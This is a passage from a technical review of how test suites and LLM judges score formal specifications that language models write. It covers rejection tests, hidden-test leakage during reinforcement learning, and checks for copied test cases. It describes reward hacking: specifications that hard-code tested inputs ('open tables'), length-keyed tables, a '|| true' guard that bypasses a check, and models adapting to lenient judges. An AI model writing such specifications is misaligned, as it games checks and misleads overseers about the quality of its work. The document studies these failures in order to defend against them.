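Without rejection tests, a quarter of the gpt5.3-codex specifications that seemed correct would have been false successes. The ranking would also have been misleading, since gpt5.3-codex trails gemini-3.1pro by 6 points on acceptance tests alone and by 20 on the full suite.

Open tables would appear among these eliminated specifications, because open tables pass all acceptance tests. But the examples that Agarwal and colleagues describe are ordinary mistakes, and none lists the sample cases. In one task, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. gpt5.3-codex wrote a helper function to compare these ratios but never used it, so its postcondition accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. The postcondition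 by kimi-k2.6 didn't even require the chosen sticks to be among those given. For sticks of length 1, 1, 10000 and 10000, it accepted 12, 12, 1 and 1.

The sample tests couldn't have revealed either mistake because they are all acceptance tests, which a specification that accepts everything would pass. An agent fitting only the samples would therefore have no reason to write a table. It would be more likely to produce a loose specification, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary carelessness. The prompt also includes an instruction to work from the problem statement and not merely tune the specification to the visible tests.

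In a task about counting the grid points covered by a set of circles, gemini-3.1pro wrote a long postcondition that rejected correct answers, including the answer to the worked example in the problem statement. A specification fitted to the examples would have accepted that answer, so this case is clear evidence against fitting. But there are only a few such case studies, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't train the models on the test score, so the cases are weak evidence of what a model would write after thousands of rewarded attempts.

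The results also suggest that faulty tests make few of the tasks impossible. For at least 86% of the tasks, at least one model wrote a specification that passed every test.

### What more tests changed

To find out whether the suite was large enough, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what smaller suites would have caught. If a specification passes P of the T tests of one kind, a random selection of k of them includes at least one failure with probability

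1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from T. For example, if a specification fails 2 of 29 tests, nine of those tests would reveal a failure 53% of the time.

With very few tests, all six models appeared much better than they were. Their success rates fell sharply as the number of tests of each kind grew, but changed little beyond 25 to 50 per kind. Tests using correct outputs kept revealing new failures the longest, up to about 50 to 75 tests for some models. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that their suite captures most of the failures these kinds of tests would expose, because more tests mostly expose failures already found.

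This is good evidence that the suite contains more tests than it needs for the mistakes it can detect, but it doesn't show that few mistakes remain, because the calculation counts only specifications that fail the full suite. A near-table with a fault too rare for any of the tests to catch would count as correct at every suite size. The curves also describe ordinary mistakes, many of which affect a large share of cases. A model trained against hidden tests might make fewer of those, and the remaining faults would be the ones the tests usually miss.

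A model may have seen some of the hidden tests in its original training data, because Codeforces displays many of its tests and hacks publicly. Tasks from contests held after that training would avoid this problem, and the pipeline that built the benchmark can convert new problems as they appear.

### When the scoring tests are in the prompt

Rejection tests catch almost nothing in the data pipeline of Wang and colleagues, where the model that writes a specification can read the tests. Only 0.24% of candidate specifications (the eight cases mentioned earlier) passed every valid input but failed on an invalid one. Only 4 of 3,195 executable postconditions (0.13%) accepted every correct output but failed on a wrong one. All four had the same bug, which lost part of the output while converting it to another format.

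In Verus-SpecGym, hidden rejection tests determined whether gpt5.3-codex succeeded on 19% of tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the models, problems and tests all differ, and Verus-SpecGym has about ten times as many wrong outputs per task. But the difference is large, and showing the model the tests plausibly explains much of it. Wang and colleagues say the rejection tests act as part of the problem statement. A model that reads that an output is wrong can rule it out before anyone runs the test.

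A pass on a shown test is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on a hidden one, even if the model never copies anything. In later checks of this dataset, for example, a manual review of the programs and specifications for the 300 test problems found errors in 21, and proving the programs correct revealed an error in one more. All of these files had passed every shown test.

Showing a model the tests can also raise its score directly. Wang and colleagues ran several frontier models, none of which they had trained, on the benchmark of Ye and colleagues, with and without test cases in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that produced a correct specification.

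| Model | Without tests | With tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-5 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 8.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.2 | 77.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.9 | 60.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.8 | 67.3 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.7 | 53.8 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42.1 | 85.1 | 43.0 |

Wang and colleagues think such gains occur because the tests clarify ambiguous descriptions. For example, the description of the problem about removing an array element doesn't say what happens if the index is too large, but one test marks index 5 as invalid for an array of five elements. A model that sees this test can work out the intended precondition, that the index must be smaller than the length of the array.

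The model could instead have copied the test by writing a precondition that excludes only index 5 for that one array. This precondition and the general one both pass if the scorer reuses the tests in the prompt, but only the general one rejects a new invalid input, such as index 2 for a two-element array.

Clarification seems too weak to explain all of GPT-5.6-Sol's gain. Ye and colleagues rewrote vague descriptions by hand to make them suitable for writing specifications. Claude-Opus-5 succeeded in 77.8% of attempts from those descriptions alone, so ambiguity that would confuse any reader can account for only about 22 of the 43 points. The rest must have more to do with GPT-5.6-Sol itself. It may have copied the tests, but it may also read descriptions in unusual ways that the tests correct. The two prompts also differ in that, without tests, the model has to make up its own cases, and a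 mistake in one of them could make an answer fail even if its specification is right.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing the model the usual tests and scoring its specifications on new inputs, with correct outputs from the reference solution and new wrong outputs. The score should stay near 85% if the tests clarify the task, and fall towards 42% or below if the model copies them. The experimenters would need to keep all the usual tests in the prompt, because holding some back for scoring would give the model less information, which alone might lower the score.

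Two other comparisons would help. The experimenters could replace the tests in the prompt with a sentence that resolves the ambiguity, such as "the index must be smaller than the length of the array". That would give the model the same information but no cases to copy. They could also give the model two different sets of tests for the same problem and compare the resulting specifications. General specifications should agree on nearly all inputs, while specifications that copy the tests would each be right mainly for the tests in their own prompt.

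### How repeated scoring leaks hidden tests

A model or a developer can learn about hidden tests from scores alone. In the array example, if the weak specification's score rises after someone adds a row for [3,1,4,1,5], they can infer that this array is probably in the suite and keep the row.

The formula for missed faults assumes that the tests had no influence on the specification. Suppose instead that a developer tries K specifications, each with a fault that affects at least a share e of cases. If the developer chose all of them before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one passes is at most

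K(1 − e)ⁿ

If a specification is wrong on 1% of inputs, the tester needs 299 tests to keep the probability that it passes them all below 5%. With 160 such specifications, the tester needs 804 tests, less than three times as many, to keep the probability that at least one passes them all below 5%.

The same bound holds if the tester reports only whether a specification passed the whole suite and the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier report must have been a failure, so the developer could have written out the whole sequence of attempts in advance. But if the tester reports how many of 12 tests each specification passed, the developer can respond differently to each of the 13 possible reports. After two reports, there are up to 169 possible third attempts. The calculation has to allow for all of them, so the number of tests needed can grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

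Statisticians know this problem from holdout sets, data that analysts set aside to check their conclusions. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who tried to predict random labels. The analyst used the holdout set to choose which variables to keep, then tested the resulting predictor on the same set. It appeared to be right more than 60% of the time, although no predictor could do better than 50% on new data.

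Their remedy is to reveal as little as possible about the holdout set. When an analyst asks for a result, the algorithm calculates it on both the open data and the holdout set. If the two results are close, it returns the one from the open data, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget. The holdout set can then check a very large number of analyses, provided that only a few of them overfit.

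*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants see a public score after each submission. An entrant can submit random answers, keep the sets that score above average by chance, and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on the public test set without predicting anything. The Ladder algorithm counters this by announcing a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the entrant learns much less.

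Both methods need a large test set. With 12 tests, a single test changes the score by about 8 percentage points, so noise large enough to hide one test's result would also hide most real improvements. The methods are better suited to a score averaged over a whole benchmark than to the reward for a single program.

### A test suite reused over 20 epochs

Reinforcement learning also uses the scores of earlier answers to adjust later ones, although no person reads the results. Huang and colleagues make 20 passes through the training programs, generating eight answers per program in each pass. If the tests stay the same, about 12 rejection tests score up to 160 answers for each program. Their reward gives partial credit, and this kind of graded feedback leaks the most information about the hidden tests.

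The verification gate limits this, because an answer whose proof fails never reaches the tests and so reveals nothing about them. If a tenth of the answers verified, about 16 per program would reach the tests. If one in 200 of those contained a correct row for a tested input (an invented rate), about 8% of the programs would produce at least one such answer during training. Guessing a tested input may be easier than it seems, because people and language models often choose the same simple examples, such as [1,2,3].

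A less obvious kind of leakage can occur without guessed inputs. Among several general but incomplete postconditions, training favors those that happen to reject the wrong outputs in the suite. For example, if the wrong outputs for some program are mostly negative, the clause that the result is at least 0 will receive too high a reward. The score on the training tests then overstates how many wrong outputs the specifications reject in general.

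This effect is inferred from the training setup, not measured, and there are reasons to expect it to be small. A row for one program helps only with that program, while better general conditions help with many. Huang and colleagues' main results come from programs outside the training set, so learning the training tests couldn't have inflated them directly. Wang and colleagues train for only one epoch, which leaves little room for this kind of leakage, but their model can read the tests anyway.

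Tests can also leak through error messages. Wang and colleagues give the model the failed test cases when they ask it to repair an answer. Leaving the tests out of the first prompt but keeping this feedback would still show the model some of them at the next attempt. Verus-SpecGym avoids this by giving feedback only on the sample tests.

### Rotating tests and keeping some apart

Rotating the tests can reduce leakage. Suppose a program has wrong outputs for 20 inputs and each epoch uses five of them. A table row for one input then earns extra reward in about a quarter of the epochs, while the general property earns it in all of them. A complete table also needs 20 rows instead of five. The answers that GRPO compares with each other should still face the same tests, since otherwise some would gain an advantage from easier tests.

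Rotating the hidden tests slows the leak of information about them but doesn't stop it, because the model can eventually learn the whole pool. Using new tests in every epoch would prevent that, but someone would have to produce and label them.

Whether or not the tests rotate, a separate set of tests for the training programs can measure the leakage, provided it never affects the reward. If scores on the rewarded tests improve steadily while scores on the separate ones level off, the model is fitting the rewarded tests. Tests on new programs measure whether the model has become better at writing specifications in general, but a model could improve on those and still have memorized rows for some of the old programs.

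Evaluation sets also become less reliable with use. In each of three runs of Verus-SpecGym, gpt5.3-codex succeeded on 56% to 58% of the tasks, and it succeeded at least once on 76% of them. If a developer used the hidden tests to select the successful attempts, the 76% would partly result from that selection, and some of the chosen specifications might have passed by luck. Checking them fairly would require tests that weren't used to select them.

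Choosing the best checkpoint from a training run has the same effect on a smaller scale. On a benchmark of 189 problems, the standard error of a score can be as large as 3.6 points. If six checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because the checkpoints are all tested on the same problems, so their errors are correlated. Wang and colleagues avoid this bias for their main models by reporting the final checkpoint of each run.

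## Generating fresh inputs and wrong outputs

Hidden tests, rotating tests and separate tests for measuring leakage all need new cases. A trusted program can usually compute the correct output for a new valid input. Good rejection tests are harder to make, because even flawed specifications reject most wrong outputs. For the input [3,1,4,1,5], almost any serious attempt to specify the largest element rejects −7, but an output of 100 can expose specifications that don't require the result to be in the array.

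### From a program to a test suite in seven steps

Huang and colleagues start with Dafny programs that already have specifications. Their pipeline processes each program as follows:

1. A script selects one method in the file as the target.
2. It turns the method's specification into a single condition, Pre ⇒ Post, that takes an input and an output and returns true or false.
3. It compiles this condition and drops the program if compilation fails.
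4. A language model proposes inputs that follow different paths through the code or lie near or outside the limits of the precondition. The pipeline runs the method to get each output. If a run fails, the model has up to three rounds to fix the input.
5. The model proposes wrong outputs for each input, such as results that are off by one.
6. A script runs all the tests and calculates the share of wrong outputs that the existing specification rejects.
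7. Another language model looks for wrong outputs that could still slip through. If it finds a weakness, the pipeline adds a description of it to the prompts for steps 4 and 5 and repeats steps 4 to 6. Otherwise, the suite is finished.

Step 7 exists because a perfect rejection rate may mean either that the specification is accurate or that the tests are too easy. While building a suite, the researchers therefore prefer wrong outputs that the existing specification accepts. In one of their examples, the specification requires an array of at least two elements and a result of at least 0. The pair [5] with 3 is a useful test because the precondition excludes [5], so the combined condition accepts any output. The pair [3,1,2] with 5 is useful because 5 satisfies the postcondition. The pair [3,1,2] with −4 would add nothing because the specification already rejects it.

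The search looks for gaps in the dataset's own specification. Specifications that a model writes during training may have other gaps, which the finished suite catches only if its tests happen to cover them.

After removing duplicates and broken tests, Huang and colleagues had 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs. The model calls cost about $250, or 5 cents per program. By comparison, training the four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't report results without step 7, so it is unclear how much the extra search adds.

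### Wrong outputs that exploit a named flaw

Wang and colleagues give a language model a valid input with its correct output and ask it for a wrong output. The model must first name a flaw that a weak postcondition could have, then write an output that this flaw would let through. For example, a postcondition might require a feasible solution but not the best one, so the model writes a feasible solution that isn't the best. Other suggested types of wrong output include near misses, answers that no solution could reach, and answers to a version of the problem with one constraint relaxed.

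The prompt for invalid inputs follows the same idea. If n must lie between 1 and 8, the input 9 exposes any precondition that omits the upper limit or sets it at 10. The input 1,000 would expose only the first error.

The pipeline accepts a proposed wrong output only if it differs from the reference solution's output in more than the order of its items. This prevents false rejection tests for tasks where order doesn't matter, such as finding the elements that two arrays share. But for sorting, it removes the most useful wrong outputs. If a postcondition requires the right items but not increasing order, the only wrong outputs it accepts are rearrangements of the correct answer, and the pipeline can't use any of these as rejection tests.

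The pipeline checks invalid inputs less strictly. It drops any that match a known valid example, but no trusted program confirms that the rest are invalid. This may be how the mislabelled valid inputs described earlier got into the dataset. Building the tests for 3,109 problems cost $98, or about 3 cents per problem.

### Wrong outputs from faulty programs

Faulty programs are another source of wrong outputs. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 language models on 40 Python tasks, each with a correct program and a human-written specification. The tool Pynguin generates inputs that exercise as many of the program's branches as possible. A second tool, Poodle, makes small changes to the program, and Pynguin generates inputs for each changed version, or mutant. If the human-written postcondition rejects a mutant's output, the input and output become a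 rejection test.

The weaknesses this exposes depend on the changes. For [3,1,4,1,5], a mutant of the array method that compares elements the wrong way round returns 1, and one that stops one element early returns 4. A postcondition that requires only that no element exceeds m rejects both, but it accepts the 6 returned by a mutant that adds 1 to the result.

The benchmark began with 603 manual tests for postconditions, which covered every branch of the correct programs. The tools added 1,662 more. Of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that had passed the manual tests, 32 (9.6%) failed at least one generated test. This figure covers all the generated tests, so it doesn't isolate the mutants' contribution, but it does show that covering every branch of a program isn't enough to check its specification. For example, a test suite can run every line of the array method without testing whether the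 postcondition accepts 100.

*CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) took its wrong outputs from faulty solutions written by language models, much as Endres and colleagues had done earlier. For each of 2,494 programming problems, three models proposed inputs, which the researchers submitted to the official online judge. The judge either rejected an input as invalid or returned the correct output. The researchers repeated this until they had 50 valid and 50 invalid inputs, where the problem allowed that many. Three other models then wrote ten solutions each, and the researchers kept every output that differed from the judge's as a wrong output, an average of 67.8 per problem. The method works less well on easy problems, because it yields no wrong outputs when all 30 solutions are correct.

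Gemini-2.5-Pro's specifications accepted every valid case for 88.1% of the problems, but they also rejected every invalid input and wrong output for only 46.2%. Wrong outputs may explain only a minority of these failures. When Chen and colleagues classified the errors of two other models, 48% and 54% concerned the types or ranges of inputs.

The benchmark also includes 500 issues from large open-source Python projects. For these, the wrong behaviour comes from the real code before developers fixed a bug. A specification must accept the fixed version and reject the old one on tests that reveal the bug. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's specifications rejected the faulty behaviour for 57.2% of issues and accepted the correct behaviour for 37.4%, but did both for only 20.2%. Many of them therefore seemed to detect the bug only because they were too strict or didn't work at all.

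| Test builders | Source of new inputs | Source of correct outputs | Source of wrong outputs | Wrong outputs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | language model | the given program | language model | about 12 |
| Wang and colleagues | stored examples and language model | reference solution | language model that names a flaw | 3 |
| Prasetya and colleagues | Pynguin | correct program | mutants | not reported separately |
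| Chen and colleagues, single functions | three language models | online judge | faulty solutions by language models | about 68 |

### More wrong outputs or more inputs

Adding wrong outputs for an input that an open table lists never exposes the table. Suppose a suite has k inputs, each with the same number of wrong outputs, and an open table has correct rows for r of those inputs. The table rejects r/k of the wrong outputs, however many there are per input.

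Under Huang and colleagues' reward formula, each table row that matches an input in a five-input suite adds 0.50 × 1/5 = 0.10 to the reward, whether the input has three wrong outputs or 300. With 50 inputs, each matching row adds 0.01. If all the inputs are new, r is zero and the table rejects none of the wrong outputs.

A simple script can make such a test by generating a new array such as [2,8,6], running the trusted program to get the correct output, 8, and adding 1 to get a wrong output, 9.

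A good test suite needs new inputs to detect specifications that copy their test cases. It also needs plausible wrong outputs, carefully chosen to detect specifications that are general but too weak because they leave out a condition. If a specification describes the shared elements of two arrays, for example, a tester might need an output that omits one shared element and keeps the rest.

### Random inputs and the search for counterexamples

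Property-based testing automates the search for new inputs. A tester writes down a property that should always hold, and a tool draws random values until it finds a counterexample or reaches a limit. For a task with one correct output per input, let R be the reference solution and Pre_ref the reference precondition. Three properties of a specification are worth testing:

- Pre(x) ⇔ Pre_ref(x), which fails if the precondition admits or excludes the wrong inputs.
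- Post(x, R(x)) for every valid x, which fails if the postcondition is too strict.
- y ≠ R(x) ⇒ ¬Post(x, y) for every valid x, which fails if the postcondition is too loose.

If its precondition is correct, an open table can fail only the third property. Wang and colleagues tested their models' specifications for the first two with Plausible, a property-based testing tool for Lean, so those checks alone couldn't have exposed such a table. In their survey of related work, they write that LeetProof, a Lean system by Feng and colleagues (2026), checks specifications with an LLM judge and then with property-based testing.

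Random testing works poorly when few random inputs are valid. Wang and colleagues also used Plausible to check the 300 reference programs in their test set against the executable postconditions. It found no counterexamples, but 86 of the checks were inconclusive because Plausible rarely generated valid inputs. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted array, and ten different numbers in random order are sorted only about once in 3.6 million tries. A generator that sorts each list avoids the problem, but someone has to write it for that task.

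Random outputs have a similar weakness. Suppose a postcondition for sorting requires the right items but doesn't check their order, and the input contains each digit from 0 to 9 once. Only about 0.04% of random lists of ten digits contain the same items, and the postcondition rejects all the others. An open table without a row for this input would wrongly accept almost any random list. Random testing can therefore expose a table quickly but miss an ordinary mistake that a language model would check for.

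### Missing limits on inputs

Two reviewers checked 100 accepted specifications from Wang and colleagues' final models and found ten faulty preconditions that both the fixed tests and the random tests had missed. The reviewers didn't know which model had written a specification or how it had done in the random tests. Each checked 60, and they agreed on all 20 that both had checked. Seven of the faulty preconditions came from the larger model and three from the smaller one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

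Three of the ten preconditions lacked a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. Three lacked a limit on the range of values or the characters allowed, three lacked a condition on the input's structure, and one lacked a time format. Plausible had compared each precondition with the reference, but random inputs rarely reach such limits. If a task guarantees that a list adds up to at most 2,147,483,647 and the tool draws ten numbers between −100 and 100, no sum can exceed 1,000, so drawing more samples this way would never reveal that the limit is missing.

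The fixed tests contain only three invalid inputs per problem, but a precondition can have more than three limits. One problem in the paper is to decide whether some stretch of a list adds up to a multiple of k. Its precondition has seven limits: two on the length of the list, two on its elements, one on its sum and two on k. The invalid inputs are an empty list, a list containing −1 and a list containing 1,000,000,001, so four of the seven limits go untested.

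The limit on the sum would be easy to test, because a list with three elements of 1,000,000,000 exceeds it without breaking any other limit. The maximum length of 100,000 can't be tested, because the pipeline allows at most 128 items. A better rule would be to generate, for each stated limit, one invalid input that breaks only that limit.

Since the postconditions were correct, the missing limits mainly make proofs harder: a program must also handle inputs that should never occur.

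### When the labels are unreliable

If a task has several correct answers, an output that differs from the reference output may still be correct. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only problems with a single accepted answer, excluding 184 of the 4,314 Codeforces problems they considered. In a separate evaluation on recent contest problems, they excluded 28 of 118 for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues treat every output that the program doesn't return as wrong. A specification that lets a binary search return either position of a repeated number can therefore lose reward, and it also fails Zeng and colleagues' equivalence check. This rule fits the aim of describing the program as it is, but it favors specifications that include accidental details, such as which position the program returns.

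The same problem can affect wrong outputs from faulty solutions. Chen and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a task that asks for the positions of two numbers with a given sum. For [3,2,4] and a sum of 6, the listed answer is [1,2], but the sample specification also accepts [2,1]. A literal comparison with the judge's output would mark [2,1] as wrong and produce a false rejection test, which the sample specification would fail. Prasetya and colleagues avoid this by using a human-written postcondition to decide whether an output is wrong. But that postcondition is the kind of specification that the models are supposed to write, so the method suits benchmarks better than large training sets.

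Reference solutions can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues dropped 361 of the Codeforces problems (8.4%) because no available solution reproduced the stored tests. A solution that passes the stored tests may still fail on the new inputs a generator runs it on. Running two independently written solutions and discarding inputs on which they disagree would remove many bad labels, but not those caused by a mistake both share.

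Rounding creates less clear-cut cases. In one of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks, the program divides and then rounds down, and a postcondition written by GPT-4o failed a single test because floating-point arithmetic is imprecise. The researchers consider the postcondition arguably correct because the task description doesn't ask for exact arithmetic.

### Specifications that are hard to run

The pipeline of Huang and colleagues can use a specification only if Dafny can execute it. In the largest dataset, Step 3 removed 1,146 of the 6,761 programs (17%) that reached it. Missing names or dependencies caused 897 of these removals, according to the paper's breakdown, so better packaging might recover many of those programs. The paper presents the whole loss as a result of excluding specifications that can't run, such as those with conditions over infinitely many values, but it attributes only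 43 removals to such conditions or to ghost code, which exists only for proofs.

The pipeline lost even more programs before step 3. It couldn't find or package a suitable method in 9,145 of the 15,906 verified programs, often because the methods were inside classes. In the end, 4,663 programs had usable tests.

Lahiri's method, which has the verifier prove each verdict, would avoid executing the specification. When Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten programs, running the tests took about 1 second per program, while the proofs took 7.7 seconds on average. The proofs took about twice as long as the tests for the training programs, and 14 times as long for the longer evaluation programs. Scoring already takes 47.8% of the time in each training step, so this slowdown would leave expensive GPUs idle. Counting the verifier's error messages is also an unreliable way to score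 a specification, because one failed proof can produce several messages.

Wang and colleagues avoid these proofs by adding an executable postcondition, but it can be slow enough to limit which inputs they can use. Their instructions recommend checking at most about 10,000 candidates per test. When the problem is to count special subsequences, the postcondition checks every subset of the positions in a list. A list of 13 items has 8,192 subsets and a list of 14 has 16,384, so tests that follow the recommendation are limited to lists of about 13 items, although the problem allows up to 100,000.

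### Making new tests during training

Huang et al. and Wang et al. both fix their tests before training. Rerunning Huang et al.'s whole pipeline for each of their 20 epochs would cost up to $5,000. That would make leakage harder, but most of the money would go on wrong outputs that target general weaknesses, which aren't needed to catch tables.

Generating inputs after the model has written its specifications takes less computation. For each group of specifications that GRPO compares, a script could draw a few valid inputs, run the trusted program on them to get the correct outputs, and alter those outputs to make wrong ones. All the specifications in the group would be tested on the same new cases, and none could contain rows copied from them. Once each task has a generator of valid inputs, this requires no further calls to a language model.

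The method would also work when the prompt contains tests. Wang and colleagues could keep their nine cases in the prompt to clarify the task and also score specifications on new ones. An open table copied from the prompt, or a precondition that admits only the table's inputs, would then fail a test and get 0.2 instead of the full reward. Neither group has tried this, so its effect on training is unknown. In related work on ordinary code, *EvolveCoder* (Ruan and colleagues, 2026) evolves test cases through adversarial verification for reinforcement learning.

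A more ambitious version would apply step 7 of Huang and colleagues' pipeline to the model's latest specifications, searching for wrong outputs that those specifications accept. The tests would then adapt as the model's mistakes change. However, each training run would need its own search, and the average reward would no longer be comparable over time, because harder tests could lower it even while the specifications improved. A fixed set of separate tests would still be needed to measure progress.

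When tests can change during training, something other than the model has to decide which labels are right. While Wang and colleagues were building their dataset, 113 failures were attributed to test cases during repairs. A second model traced 55 of these to the commands that ran the tests, 52 to an earlier plan, and none to the stored tests. However, the mislabelled valid inputs show that some stored tests were wrong. A trusted program can check a disputed output, but checking whether an input is valid requires a reference precondition or a person who reads the problem statement.

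## Inspecting and restricting the text of a specification

Anyone who compares the open table for the array method with the method's tests can see that the table lists them, because `[3,1,4,1,5]` appears in both. A script or a language model can also read the specification, and neither needs new tests, a trusted program or a proof. Such tables are hard to detect because there are many ways to write the same one, and some correct specifications look like such tables.

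### Searching for copied test cases

The simplest check searches the specification for values from the tests. A list of five numbers rarely appears in both by chance, so a match is strong evidence of copying. But the search fails if the model writes the value differently. In Dafny, `[3,1,4,1] + [5]` is the same list, and a text search for `[3,1,4,1,5]` would miss it. The model can even leave the lists out, because the three tested arrays have different lengths:

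```
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures a.Length == 5 ==> m == 5
  ensures a.Length == 2 ==> m == 9
  ensures a.Length == 1 ==> m == 7
```

This table of lengths passes all the known tests.

A script can catch the first trick by evaluating constant expressions before comparing them. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they checked that models had copied the tests correctly into the `#guard` commands. The commands matched the expected text exactly for 90.0% of the problems in their dataset. The other 303 problems needed a symbol-by-symbol comparison or a language model's judgment, even though the models had no incentive to disguise anything. Evaluating constants doesn't expose the table of lengths, which contains none of the tested arrays.

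The search can also flag correct specifications. For example, the correct rule for leap years mentions 4, 100 and 400, and a careful tester would include the years 100 and 400 among the inputs. Such overlaps are likely because good tests often use the limits and special values in the problem statement. Exempting every value in the statement would prevent these false alarms, but it would also exempt the values in the statement's worked examples, which most statements include and which are often among the tests.

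A stricter rule would reject any condition that singles out one input. This would exclude the legitimate clause for the empty array in Huang and colleagues' version of the method, and it would miss n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3), which has no branches. Wang and colleagues give zero reward for special-casing test inputs, but they don't explain how they detect it in specifications. In their published condensed prompts, only the one for the program judge includes an instruction to report branches on particular inputs. Their dataset pipeline also waived that judge's objections after two retries, so five programs that the judge had rejected for replaying test cases stayed in the dataset.

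A model could also get around the rule that a guard must call one of its own definitions by writing `#guard isValidInput [7] || true`, which passes whatever the definition returns, so the comparison with the given tests is still necessary. A legitimate guard that only confirms the value of a constant such as 10⁹ + 7 isn't penalized, but it doesn't count towards the 12 guards that a specification normally needs. These rules make sure that the real tests run, but they can't detect a table, because a table passes those tests.

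### Judges that classify specifications

An LLM judge can consider what a specification means as well as how it is written. One of the judges in Wang and colleagues' recipe sorts specifications into three categories. Suppose the task is to find the length r of the longest increasing subsequence of a list:

- A declarative specification requires that some increasing subsequence has length r and that none is longer.
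- An enumerative specification states the same condition, but over a list of all subsequences that it builds itself.
- A tautological specification computes r, for example with a recurrence that a programmer might use to solve the problem.

The judge's instructions include tables among the ways to compute an answer. This may refer to the tables of intermediate results that many algorithms use, but the judge also seems to have classified copied test cases as tautological when it evaluated the model trained without judges.

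The middle category exists partly because judges with only two verdicts classified enumerative specifications poorly. It also separates specifications that need rewriting from those that lack the right kind of condition. When a specification isn't declarative, the judge must describe a better one in at most three sentences. In repair rounds that started from an enumerative specification, the larger model produced a fully accepted declarative one 74.1% of the time, and the smaller model did so 54.6% of the time.

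The reward of 0.1 for tautological specifications keeps training from reinforcing them, but a correct declarative specification also receives 0.1 instead of 1 if the judge misclassifies it as tautological.

Another judge compares the specification with the problem statement and must support each finding with concrete values. To report that a specification is too loose, the judge must quote the missing clause and give a value that the specification accepts but the problem rules out. For the open table, it could give the output 6 for [2,8,6]. To report that a specification is too strict, the judge must give a valid input, its correct output and the part of the specification that rejects it.

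This rule discourages vague objections and makes findings checkable. A script could run the executable postcondition on the named values, discard false findings, and save the rest as new tests. The drawback is that a faulty specification passes if the judge suspects the fault but does not find an example of it.

The judge also ignores conditions on the input, because its instructions assign them to the precondition. No judge compares the precondition with the statement, so a precondition that admits only the tested arrays would go undetected unless it failed a test or triggered the rule against special-casing.

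### How often judges are wrong

Agarwal and colleagues measured a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with the results of their hidden tests. They gave the judge, gpt5.3-codex, the problem statement, a few of the original tests and a specification that the same model had written, and asked whether the specification was correct. They made this comparison for the 527 specifications that compiled.

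| Judge's verdict | Passes the hidden tests | Fails a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 49 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 49 of the 191 specifications that failed a test (26%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed, though some of those may have had faults that the tests missed. Among specifications that compiled, filtering with this judge would still have raised the share that passed the tests from 64% to 86%.

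The same judge would be much less reliable for a model that is usually wrong. Suppose only 10% of a model's specifications are correct, about the level at which the smaller model of Wang and colleagues started reinforcement learning. With the error rates above, the judge would approve about 32% of all specifications, made up of 9% that are correct and 23% that are wrong, so about seven in ten approved specifications would be wrong. Running tests first removes many of the wrong specifications, but not a table of the shown tests.

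No one has measured the error rates of Wang and colleagues' judges in the same way. In their dataset, the three specification judges rejected between 1.7% and 3.8% of the components that had passed the tests. Later proof attempts exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 problems, and the judges had approved all 31. In one problem, a judge identified a defect but accepted it on a second reading.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Two DeepSeek models that reviewed the same 79 plans for programs agreed on 82% of the overall verdicts, but much less about particular faults. Among plans that at least one model marked with a given fault, both marked it in 0% to 75% of cases, depending on the fault. Each model ranked the other's plans above its own, so this small comparison shows no sign that they favored their own work. It did not test judgments of specifications directly.

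### Training against a fixed judge

A judge that consistently misses one kind of error can be exploited like a test suite with a gap. If it reliably approves some wrong specifications, reinforcement learning makes them more common. No published experiment tests this directly for specifications, but Wang and colleagues' runs offer some evidence.

In the run that never executed the tests, 49.7% of the programs from steps 41 to 50 got past compilation and the judges, compared with 19.7% when the tests ran too. At step 50, only 26.0% of its programs for the held-out problems were correct. The judges were clearly too lenient about code, but the model didn't collapse, and its code score reached 37.6% by step 150. Its specification score on Verina, which involves no judge, also kept rising. This is evidence that the model didn't severely exploit the judges within 150 steps.

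The full recipe ran for longer, but the judges that helped set the reward also scored the held-out problems, so that score would not reveal a weakness in the judges that the model had learned to exploit. During the second half of training, the judges' score rose by 12 points while the score on Verina with hidden tests barely changed. This pattern could mean that the model learned to satisfy the judges, but the explanations discussed earlier, such as better use of shown tests, would also produce it.

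The human review of accepted specifications found errors only in preconditions, which no judge checked. This is evidence against the idea that the model fooled the judges about postconditions. By contrast, a review and proofs of 300 problems from the dataset, which prompted models had written, found errors in 3 preconditions and 10 postconditions. Training may have improved postconditions, which the judges inspected, but not preconditions. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the two sets, and nobody reviewed the specifications that the trained models wrote before reinforcement learning.

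A model can also adapt to a judge without further training. On 75 recent contest problems, the larger model's first specification was accepted 26.7% of the time. When it could revise its answer using feedback from the compiler and judges, it got an accepted specification for 82.7% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 61.3% for 16 independent attempts. The feedback probably helped the model fix real errors, but the same judges also decided whether it had succeeded. If a judge had an independent 26% chance of accepting each wrong specification, it would accept at least one of four 70% of the time.

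Evaluating with a different judge would help separate specifications that are better from those that only score higher with the first judge. Both judges might miss the same flaws, so some human review would still be necessary.

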